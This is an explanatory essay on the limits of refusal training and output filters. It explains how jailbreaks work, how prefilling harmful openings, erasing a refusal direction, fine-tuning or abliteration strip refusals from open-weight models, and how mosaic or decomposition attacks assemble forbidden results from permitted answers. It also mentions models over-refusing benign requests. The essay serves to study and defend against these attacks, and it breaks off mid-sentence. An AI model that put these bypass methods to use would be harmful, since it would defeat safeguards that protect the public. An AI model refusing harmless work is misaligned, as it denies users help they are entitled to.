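# Is refusal training a robust safeguard? Jailbreaks, split tasks and the limits of filtering what a model says

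## What is refusal training, and what would make it robust?

Refusal training trains a language model to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a company's network. AI developers combine it with filters, which are separate systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Critics such as Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (*LLM Censorship*, 2023) argue that these measures can give no guarantee, because the model keeps its abilities and a user can assemble a forbidden result from permitted answers. The developers concede much of this but maintain that their safeguards work. Both sides can be right, because "robust" has at least three meanings here, and an argument that settles the question for one meaning may not settle it for the others.

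### From predicting text to declining requests

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model repeatedly guesses the next word or word fragment in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. Over trillions of words, the parameters come to encode knowledge of the subjects the text covers, such as chemistry, law, cookery and programming, because predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook takes some chemistry. Nobody selects this knowledge fact by fact, though developers do choose and filter the text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which the AI company released in September 2026, lists text from the public web, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, with some filtering and removal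 of duplicates.

After pretraining, a model can continue text, but it does not reliably answer questions and has no particular tendency to refuse them. Developers train it to do both in a second stage, called post-training. One method is to show the model example requests paired with the answers the developer wants, which for some requests are refusals or partial answers that leave out the dangerous detail. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring must also penalise needless refusals, because a model rewarded only for refusing would soon refuse everything.

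Developers also train against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model into giving an answer its safeguards are meant to block. OpenAI has other models invent jailbreaks and trains its own models to keep refusing despite them. All of this training affects when a model uses what it learned in pretraining, but removes little or none of that knowledge.

### One request on its way through a system

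A pharmacology student might ask a model why some snake venoms make blood pressure collapse, and how the discovery of this effect led to captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards of a model released that September in enough detail to trace how they would handle this harmless question.

**The input filter** scans the message with a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. At this stage it checks only whether the text concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The venom question does, so the conversation goes to a slower, more thorough monitor. Most traffic never reaches that monitor, which keeps running costs down.

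**The model.** Astra itself writes the answer, and refusal training acts here. A question at textbook level should simply get its answer.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI filters the model's output by running classifiers on its activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes on its way to each word. If the pattern of activations suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a slower monitor, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, places the response in a taxonomy of threats. The monitor blocks the response if it falls into a high-risk category and otherwise lets it resume.

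**Account review.** Suppose the student asked questions every day that moved steadily from pharmacology towards producing toxins. Past a certain threshold, the account would go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI can then restrict the account, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or ban them. It can also apply a stricter refusal policy, which it reserves for users it assesses as higher risk (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

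Anthropic's arrangement is similar. For cybersecurity, a small probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and passes anything relevant to a larger classifier. When a request to Fable 5.1 is blocked, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a further check, in which the model is briefly instructed, right after answering, to rate the conversation for possible misuse and for the priority of human review. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations. At that rate, a hypothetical service with ten million harmless conversations a day would produce 100,000 wrong flags daily. The rating comes too late to stop the user from getting the answer,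 but it can reveal a campaign of misuse.

Refusal training, input filters and output filters are all output-level safeguards, which means they limit what a model says without removing what it can do. Account review instead looks at what a user has done over time.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the stacking of imperfect layers "defense in depth", a term from security engineering. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail on the same requests. Suppose refusal training misses one dangerous request in ten and the output filter misses one in twenty. If the misses are unrelated, one request in 200 gets past both. But if the same disguise gets a request past both layers, closer to one in twenty gets through. Attackers can choose the disguise they use. For this reason, OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

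### Dual-use, uplift and false positives

The venom question also shows why these systems are hard to tune. The knowledge behind it is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. The scientists who developed captopril first had to isolate the venom's toxic components, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A cardiologist and a poisoner could send the same question word for word, and a filter that reads only the text has no information about who sent it or why.

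The same difficulty arises throughout cybersecurity. In July 2026 Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Even the prohibited group, which includes writing ransomware and evading security software, contains techniques that defenders regularly practise. Anthropic prohibits these techniques because they help attackers far more than they help defenders.

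Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with a model than with the other means already available. It is about zero for the venom question, since any pharmacology textbook covers the story. Uplift changes as those other means change. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have given an attacker something no other tool could. The same jailbreak would provide no uplift today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

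If the filter blocks the student's harmless request, that is a false positive. Developers deliberately accept some false positives. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous ones get through. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the margin covered nearly all of biology, and a weaker model would have answered the student. An update in August cut these fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%, though professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered them.

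Refusal training involves the same trade-off. On OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 0.998 for safe handling of the most severe requests, up from 0.943 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for not refusing benign requests was lower than Sol's, at 0.978 compared with 0.989. That looks like a good trade-off, although benign requests presumably far outnumber severe ones, so a small drop can affect many people.

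### Three meanings of "robust"

People who call a safeguard robust, or deny that it is, may have any of these claims in mind:

- (a) No way around the safeguard exists.
- (b) Every way around it costs more than the relevant attackers can pay.
- (c) The safeguard lowers total harm, given everything else attackers can use.

The easiest way around the safeguard takes an amount *c* of resources (money, time and skill), and the best-resourced attacker the developer means to stop has an amount *B*. Claim (a) in effect requires *c* to be infinite, while claim (b) requires only that *c* > *B*. Claim (c) requires that there be less harm with the safeguard than without it.

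Neither company asserts (a). Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. OpenAI expects any model built on deep learning to have some universal jailbreaks, which are single jailbreaks that work for most requests across a whole area of misuse. One working bypass is enough to refute (a), so there is little practical dispute about whether refusal training is robust in this sense.

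Both companies aim for (b), and whether refusal training achieves it depends on the attacker. In its biological threat model for Astra, OpenAI considers a novice who pursues a known pathogen and would need tailored help repeatedly, over many steps. One leaked answer would do little for this person, so a safeguard that makes every further answer slow and uncertain may be enough. It may not be enough against a state programme with its own experts and a large budget.

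*c* is hard to estimate. OpenAI reports that one measured portion of its automated search for jailbreaks took about 200,000 GPU-hours, and that its searchers could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot. This is evidence of a serious search, but it does not establish how much work the easiest bypass takes, and somebody may find that bypass by chance in an afternoon. The work required also falls once a jailbreak is public, because the next attacker only has to use it. For this reason, Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks scores how easily an attacker can obtain a technique separately from how much work it takes to use.

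Claim (c) can be false even if the other two are true, and vice versa. A model whose safeguards never failed would prevent almost no harm if an equally capable open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain) were easily available. A safeguard that can be bypassed could still prevent a great deal of harm if most attackers are lazy, unskilled or afraid of being caught. The harm prevented also has to be weighed against the harm to defenders. OpenAI tested Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a software flaw is real and worth fixing first. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under the configuration for vetted defenders, so defenders without that vetting lose nearly all of the help.

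### The critics' argument

With these terms in place, the case against output-level safeguards fits into three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model with output-level safeguards still has the dangerous capability.
2. Many parts of a dangerous task also serve harmless purposes, so a useful model must go on supplying them.
3. A user can collect those parts through separate requests and combine them outside the model.
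4. Therefore limits on outputs cannot prevent the user from obtaining the whole.

The developers' documents support premise 1. Anthropic sells one set of parameters as two products that differ only in their safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 has the full safeguards and is for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser ones and is for vetted customers. In a test on flaws in an old version of Firefox, Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off built working exploits in 245 of 250 trials. Fable 5.1 performs about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the weaker Opus 4.8, because the classifiers keep sending those tasks to Opus 4.8.

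Premise 2 follows from dual use, but how far it holds depends partly on the developer's choices. For two months, Anthropic withheld nearly all of biology from Fable 5's users, including the harmless parts. Glukhov and colleagues note that a provider could also avoid this premise by restricting a model to a list of pre-approved answers, but that this would make the model much less useful.

The manoeuvre in premise 3 is a decomposition attack. A model that must not reveal the recipe for a certain cake may still explain how to cream butter, how hot an oven should be for sponge and how to make a glaze. A baker who knows how these steps fit together can then make the cake. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine "individually permissible steps" across sessions and accounts, so the company does not dispute that this can happen. How much the attacker must already know is an open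 question. Glukhov and colleagues assume the attacker knows how the pieces fit together, but add that the model itself might supply this knowledge. If assembling the pieces takes more expertise, fewer people can do it, and those who can needed the model less in the first place.

If the premises hold, claim (a) is false for any safeguard that judges requests one at a time. Claim (b) depends on how much effort the detour takes, and claim (c) depends on whether attackers end up worse off than they would have been with no safeguard. The argument doesn't settle either question.

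The main reply is that output limits are only one layer of defense, and that providers can make getting around them too slow, expensive and risky for most attackers by also monitoring accounts over time, vetting users of the most dangerous capabilities and banning offenders. On this view, a safeguard that a determined expert can beat is still worth having if it stops enough other attackers to outweigh the legitimate work it blocks.

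## Why does a model that refuses still have the capability?

Refusal training rewards a model for declining, and a model can decline without forgetting anything. Erasing the chemistry behind a dangerous answer would also prevent that answer, but it would worsen the model's answers to harmless chemistry questions. It is easier to leave the knowledge in place and change when the model uses it. Jain and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training often acts as a suppressive "wrapper" around existing capabilities, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats this description. Experiments since 2023 have shown where in the model this suppression occurs and how little it can take to bypass it. Some have also shown ways to strengthen it.

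### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for the jailbreaks that were then spreading on social media.

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* attributes some jailbreaks to competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims mostly agree, but a prompt can set them against each other. Suppose a developer trains a model never to reveal the ending of a certain detective novel, and a user asks for the ending but sets a style rule that no ordinary refusal could satisfy. The model has to break the rule to keep the secret. Whether it refuses depends on which part of its training has the stronger effect.

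The other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the pretraining that produced the capabilities. Pretraining text includes rare languages, codes and odd formats, and a large model learns to work in many of them. Safety training has far fewer examples of requests to refuse, and most are written in ordinary language. If the user asks about the novel using a cipher that the model learned in pretraining, the model may understand the question and still fail to refuse.

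Wei and colleagues tried about 30 prompting methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests based on the companies' own safety testing and labelled the answers by hand. When the requests were unaltered, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 and Claude answered none. Most simple techniques worked on a minority of requests, but the best combination of techniques got GPT-4 to answer 94% of them, and another combination got Claude to answer 84%. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. On 317 new requests, at least one of the three best methods worked 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% of the time on Claude.

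Two comparisons support the explanations. The first tested a technique based on competing objectives, which gave GPT-4 instructions that ruled out the usual forms of refusal. It worked on a quarter of the requests, but on none when the instructions were reversed. The second used requests written in a common text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, usually could not understand them, so the encoding was of little use against it. GPT-4 could read them and answered about a third, so its greater capability made it more vulnerable to this attack.

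Wei and colleagues therefore argued that larger models and more data alone would not solve the problem, because the conflict between objectives comes from what developers reward, and each new ability gives safety training more to cover. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they guard.

The researchers could not inspect either company's training data, so they based their explanations on which prompts worked. They also counted an on-topic answer as a success even if it was wrong. The success rates are a poor guide to current products, which developers train against machine-generated jailbreaks and protect with filters. The explanations have held up better. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses both explanations, and reports support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques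 a model resists one at a time.

### Safety in the first few words

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens. They studied Llama 2 and Gemma, open-weight model families from Meta and Google, using 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers written by another model. At each position in these answers, they compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after safety training. The probabilities differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that.

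The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(answer | request) = P(first token | request) × P(rest | request, first token)

Suppose safety training cuts the probability that a model starts a harmful answer from 0.5 to 0.0001, but leaves the probability that it finishes the answer once started at 0.9. The harmful answer will almost never appear in ordinary testing, but if someone gets the model past the first token, it will still finish the answer nine times in ten.

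When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer to the safety-trained version of Llama 2, it went on to produce harmful content in 42% of cases, and with 40 tokens, in 57%. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but this fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording, when they supplied the opening words of a refusal. The model had already learned in pretraining that text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to help, so safety training could get most of its effect just by making such openings likely.

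The training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers don't start explaining something dangerous and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the grader to penalise.

Qi and colleagues tried to correct shallow safety training by training Llama 2 on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer begins and then turns into a refusal. Afterwards, the model continued a supplied harmful opening in only 3% to 5% of cases, with a small loss in general answer quality. The success rate of an automated search for jailbreak strings fell from 66% to 19% on one set of requests. The defect can therefore be at least partly fixed. But the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning (further training) on harmful examples, which suggests that the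 knowledge was still there.

Later work has looked for other repairs. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations distinguish harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer gets longer, when read at the special tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. A system can therefore detect a harmful answer partway through, even if the model would have continued it. OpenAI relies on a similar signal to pause GPT-6 Astra's output when its activations look suspicious. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, and has the model write an assessment of the request before it answers.

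### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the activations themselves. One can treat the thousands of activations at any one step as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues averaged these points over 128 harmful instructions and again over 128 harmless ones. The difference between the averages is a direction:

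r = (average for harmful instructions) − (average for harmless instructions)

They computed this direction at several places in each model and kept the one that affected refusal most while disturbing other behaviour least. Erasing the direction means removing the part of every activation that lies along r. If r pointed north on a map, this would move every point onto the same east–west line without changing its east–west position.

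"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports experiments on 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In all of them, erasing one direction in the model's internal activations suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. With it erased, Alibaba's Qwen 72B complied with 78% of a standard set of 159 harmful requests. Llama 2 70B complied with 63%, but with only 4% when its default safety instructions preceded the request.

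The edit had little effect on the models' general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the score of the largest model in each of the five families changed by at most 1.4 percentage points, and three of the five scores changed by 0.1. Scores on a test of common misconceptions fell by 1 to 3.5 points. That test includes conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

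The claim that a single direction controls refusal has held up less well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacked some ability, and found distinct directions for them. But pushing activations along any of these directions led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two further corrections from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the activations still mark the request as harmful.

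Zhao and colleagues' result is good news for monitoring, since a classifier that reads activations may catch what the model fails to refuse. But it doesn't make the model itself safe, and *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cautions that internal measurements can't establish that what a model writes is safe.

### Removing refusal from open-weight models

Removing refusal from an open-weight model takes only a small change to its parameters. The attacker doesn't have to teach the model any chemistry or programming. The edit used by Arditi and colleagues requires no examples of harmful answers, and they estimated that it would cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model.

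Fine-tuning also removes refusals quickly. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and after six parameter updates the share of test requests that it answered harmfully rose from 1.5% to 88%. Safety training had changed the model most in the first few tokens of an answer, and the new training also corrected those tokens most strongly, so the refusals disappeared first.

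Fine-tuning can undo safe behaviour even without malicious intent. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested a newer method that trains safe behaviour using readings of the model's activations. It found that fine-tuning on 400 conversations removed the behaviour, even when all of them were harmless. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that the safe behaviour was a small update to a model whose refusals had already been stripped out.

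Editing a model's parameters to remove refusal is called "abliteration". *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that edited versions of essentially every popular open-weight model appear within days of its release. Newer models do not consistently resist abliteration better than older ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases in five pairs of models, using 972 harmful requests. Depending on the pair and the method, the newer model kept anywhere from 37 percentage points more refusal to 26 points less than the older one.

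Some defences try to make refusal harder to remove. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that refusals are easy to locate because they are short and similar. They trained three models on ordinary harmless examples and 4,289 longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a reason. After the edit, the models still refused 91% to 97% of harmful requests, compared with 14% to 21% for the same models without the defence. The edit also damaged the defended models' general abilities more, presumably because refusal was now more entangled with everything else. However, the largest model had only 7 billion parameters, and a model that resists this edit may not resist others.

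*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that trains the model to stay safe after a simulated removal of refusal. This cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 49%. Adding the same training to two earlier defences lowered the rate from 80% to 64% for one and from 76% to 55% for the other. Halving an attacker's success rate might matter a lot to a provider who can watch and ban users, but it matters less when the attacker has the model on their own computer and can try again with a different edit.

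*Fool's Gold* assumes that attackers can remove a model's refusals and tries to corrupt the answers they then get. Russinovich trains a model to behave normally until someone removes its refusals, and then to give fluent answers that contain a critical error. A harmless experiment shows that removing refusals can trigger a trained behaviour. After training under a simulated attack, one model produced a marker phrase in 0.55% of its answers before the real attack and 99.98% afterwards.

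The defence met its targets on seven of eight models. Once attacked, these seven gave fatally flawed answers to 51–90% of hazardous requests, 27 to 84 percentage points more than attacked models without the defence. An attacker who can't tell which answers are wrong may waste months on a procedure that fails. But an attacker can also ask the same question many times and combine the details that the answers share. With 64 answers per question, this method recovered a fully usable procedure for 8% of the test questions on one model and 62.5% on another. The main results also assume that the attacker has no independent source of correct information and that no undefended copy of the model is public. The defence doesn't protect against jailbreaks of the intact model.

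All of these methods leave the dangerous knowledge in the model, whereas filtering the pretraining data keeps the model from acquiring it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that models whose pretraining data had been filtered for biological threats resisted 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning, while Llama 2's refusals were largely gone after six.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

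In August 2025, OpenAI announced a different way of training safe behaviour, which it calls safe-completions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) starts from a weakness in OpenAI's earlier model o3. Given two versions of the same technical question about igniting fireworks material, o3 fully answered the neutrally worded one and refused the one that sounded more suspicious, although both answers would have contained the same information. The model had learned to respond based on the user's apparent intent, which a user can disguise.

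In safe-completion training, two graders score the model's answer from 0 to 1, one for compliance with the safety policy (*s*) and the other for helpfulness (*h*), and the reward is *h* × *s*. With made-up numbers, a complete but dangerous answer might score *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a general explanation without the dangerous details 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows. If it can't safely give any part of the answer, it earns the most reward by explaining why and suggesting an alternative.

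OpenAI tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained this way, gave safe answers more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Because those models differ in many other ways, a cleaner comparison is between two versions of one smaller model, one trained with safe-completions and the other trained to refuse. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on malicious ones. Human reviewers rated 90% of its answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version's answers more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version's more helpful 30% of the time, and the rest were ties.

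The failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 43% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 15% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

Outside tests are less encouraging. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from several developers on benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks. Answers that discussed the risky topic but left out the procedure were often still unsafe, because a general explanation can reveal a mechanism or a weak point. Models did better when they turned an ambiguous request into a safer task and answered that concretely. Small differences in wording also changed how models responded to ambiguous requests, which is the brittleness that safe-completions were meant to fix. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models on images combined with text, found that the GPT-5 family had the highest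 rate of safe completions, at an average of only 7.9%.

Safe-completions improve on plain refusal training. Because the reward multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation, which eases the conflict that Wei and colleagues called competing objectives. OpenAI also trains the model to reason about the written safety policy before it answers, so the safeguard draws on the model's abilities, a step towards safety-capability parity. But the model still has to recognise an unsafe answer in formats and situations its training didn't cover, and it still has the details it leaves out. The reward also covers only one prompt and one answer, so each in a series of general explanations can earn the full reward, whatever a user might assemble from them.

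### Hazardous knowledge with and without refusal

The most direct evidence that refusal and knowledge are separate comes from asking the same questions in two formats. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) took 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and rewrote them without the answer options. They gave both versions to two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and asked each open-ended version eight or ten times to see how often the model refused.

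The models refused a substantial share of the open-ended questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they had refused in open-ended form as on questions they had never refused. If refusal training had removed the knowledge needed to answer the refused questions, accuracy on those should have been lower.

Measurements inside Llama fit this. On open questions that the model usually refused, the similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 (1 would mean the same direction). On the same questions in multiple-choice form, it was below 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless questions. The instruction to reply with a letter accounted for most of the difference, which looks like a case of competing objectives. When Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the components that select the letter,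 the probability of starting a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. These internal effects were much weaker in Qwen.

Picking the right option out of four is easier than writing a working procedure, so the experiment doesn't show that these models could guide someone through a dangerous task. Getting past refusal also doesn't give a model skills it lacked. Young cites a study in which removing refusal raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Some jailbreaks make answers worse. In tests on models trained to refuse harmless topics, they cut accuracy by up to 92%. A weak model's abilities may not be worth much to an attacker, but refusal training changes how a model behaves without erasing what it knows, so as models improve, refusal has more dangerous knowledge to hold back.

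## How can permitted answers add up to a forbidden one?

The idea behind decomposition attacks is older than language models. In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, robots obey a First Law that forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In *The Naked Sun*, a detective novel serialized in 1956, one robot puts poison on an arrow without knowing that the substance is poison. A second robot, also unaware of the poison, hands the arrow to a boy and tells him that the novel's detective is from Earth. Bartneck (2021), in *The Laws Of Robotics*, quotes the passage to show how much the First Law depends on what a robot knows. The detective concludes that the law forbids only what a robot knows to be harmful, so a clever criminal can divide a murder among several robots.

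Neither robot in this story malfunctions. A stricter First Law would not have stopped them, because each would have needed to know what the other was doing, and only the poisoner knew that.

### Mosaic prompts

Glukhov and colleagues cite Asimov's loophole in a footnote to their 2023 paper, because it closely resembles an attack that they call mosaic prompts. Their argument starts from the principle of compositionality, an idea from the philosophy of language. It holds that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on its structure. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words, but they have different structures and so describe different events. Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden text *w* in the same way:

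w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

Here the *e*'s are pieces of text that the provider permits, and *S* is the structure that turns them into *w*.

A filter, in their definition, takes one text at a time. It passes the text on unchanged if it belongs to the permitted set, and otherwise replaces it with something permitted, such as a refusal. In a mosaic attack, every *e* belongs to the permitted set, so the filter lets each one through. The user then applies *S* without the model, so neither *S* nor *w* reaches the filter. The user can also request each piece in a new conversation, which keeps the other pieces out of the model's context. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the paper, adds that an attacker can spread the requests over several accounts, or over models from different companies.

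Suppose a family's AI assistant must not tell Anna where her surprise party will be. Anna knows that it will be in one of four towns, that 80 people are coming and that her grandfather will travel by train. In one conversation she asks which of the towns have a hall for 80 people, and in another she asks which have a railway station. Both answers are public facts, and an assistant that withheld such facts would be of little use for planning. Only one town has both, so Anna now knows where the party is. The structure *S* is her knowledge of what the party requires, which she never told the assistant.

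The filter made no mistake about any text it received, so a more accurate filter of the same kind would not have helped. The examples in the 2023 paper are malicious programs whose components also occur in ordinary software, and the same reasoning applies to them. (The paper also proves impossibility theorems about output filters, but the mosaic argument doesn't depend on them.)

Even a list of pre-approved answers would not automatically solve the problem, because the provider would also have to approve every combination of them. A list of only 1,000 answers contains about 166 million sets of three.

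### Forcing an answer and inferring one

The follow-up paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), turns this argument into a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants and can do. The paper distinguishes two kinds of attacker.

A *security adversary* tries to make the model produce a forbidden output. The usual example is someone using a jailbreak. Each request has a set of forbidden outputs, and the adversary scores 1 if the model's answer is in that set and 0 otherwise. The model is secure if the adversary scores 0 on every request.

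An *inferential adversary*, such as Anna, wants forbidden knowledge and doesn't care whether any particular answer looks forbidden. Their success is measured by how much closer the answers, taken together, bring them to that knowledge.

A model that nobody could jailbreak would be secure against the first kind of attacker, but Anna would still find her party. Glukhov and colleagues therefore warn that "robustness provides a false sense of safety". They use "robustness" to mean that the model keeps refusing however an attacker words the request. Most research on jailbreaks measures this by counting how often an attack produces a forbidden output, so it can miss a decomposition attack, which can succeed without producing one.

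Some jailbreaks look like decomposition attacks but belong to the first kind. An attacker may break a suspicious word into fragments so that the input filter misses it, or gradually steer a conversation towards a forbidden topic. Both methods end with the model writing something impermissible, which an output filter might catch. In a decomposition attack, the model never writes anything impermissible, because the attacker does the last step without it.

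### Measuring what the answers give away

To compare attacks that never produce a forbidden output, Glukhov and colleagues need a measure of how much an attacker has learned. They define *impermissible information leakage* for a question with one right answer. Let p_before be the probability that the attacker gives to the right answer before talking to the model, and p_after the probability afterwards. Then:

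leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

The logarithm measures how many times more probable the right answer now seems to the attacker. Multiplying by p_after gives more weight to gains that leave the attacker close to certain. With natural logarithms, some examples look like this:

| Belief before | Belief after | Logarithm alone | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
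| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows show why the weighting matters. In both, the attacker's belief has grown ninefold, so the logarithm alone would give them the same score. But an attacker who is 90% sure of the right answer can act on it, while one who has gone from 0.1% to 0.9% still knows almost nothing. Simple accuracy would be too coarse a measure, because it would show no gain when an attacker who already favoured the right answer, at 30%, became almost certain of it.

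Many forbidden questions have more than one right answer. For example, there may be many ways to write the same program. For these questions, Glukhov and colleagues add up the leakage over all the impermissible answers. To judge a safeguard, they also average over the system's possible replies, which gives the *expected* leakage.

The measure resembles mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, but it leaves out whatever the attacker learns about permitted answers. If Anna wrongly became convinced that the party was in another town, mutual information would count the large change in her beliefs as a failure of the safeguard. The leakage measure would not, because no forbidden information has leaked. By this standard, Russinovich's defence, which corrupts a tampered model's answers, could work, provided the attacker believed the false answers.

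A later paper, *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), does use mutual information to measure how many bits the observable part of a single reply reveals about something the attacker wants to find out. It uses this measure to bound the number of queries an attack needs.

The main weakness of the leakage measure is that it measures belief, not practical skill. It also measures the change in one particular attacker's beliefs, so the same answers leak a lot to a novice and nothing to an expert who already knew them. This fits the idea of uplift, but it means that a reply's leakage depends on who reads it.

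### A limit on leakage and its price

Data privacy researchers faced a similar problem earlier. They first tried to protect people in published datasets by deleting names and other identifiers. This failed because a combination of harmless details can be unique to one person, so anyone with some background knowledge can work out who it is. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork proposed in 2006, instead sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect what the publisher releases. Publishers usually meet the limit by adding random noise.

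Glukhov and colleagues want the same for language models. They call a safeguard an *information censorship mechanism* if it keeps the expected leakage below a chosen limit, whatever *k* questions the attacker asks and whatever the attacker believed beforehand, within an assumed range. Checking every possible set of *k* questions would be hopeless, so they work from a limit ε (epsilon) on the leakage from any single question and prove that:

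total leakage ≤ k × ε + dependence between the answers

The second term measures how much the answers reveal about each other once you already know the forbidden fact. If it is zero, the total leak is at most the sum of the individual leaks, so ten answers that may each leak up to 0.02 can leak at most 0.2 together.

When answers depend on each other in this way, a limit on each one can be worthless. Suppose the last digit of a locker code is the last digit of the sum of two random numbers, each written on a separate page. Someone who has seen one page still gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, so that page leaks nothing. Someone who has seen both pages knows the digit, so the total leakage is log 10, or about 2.30, even though each page met the strictest possible limit. The theorem still holds because the dependence term is also about 2.30, but it no longer guarantees that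 the total is small.

To show that a safeguard can meet a limit on single answers, Glukhov and colleagues adapt *randomised response*, a technique for surveys on embarrassing subjects. In such a survey, chance decides whether a respondent answers truthfully or gives a set reply, so no single reply proves anything about the person. In the version for language models, the system returns the model's answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns a blank. The provider sets:

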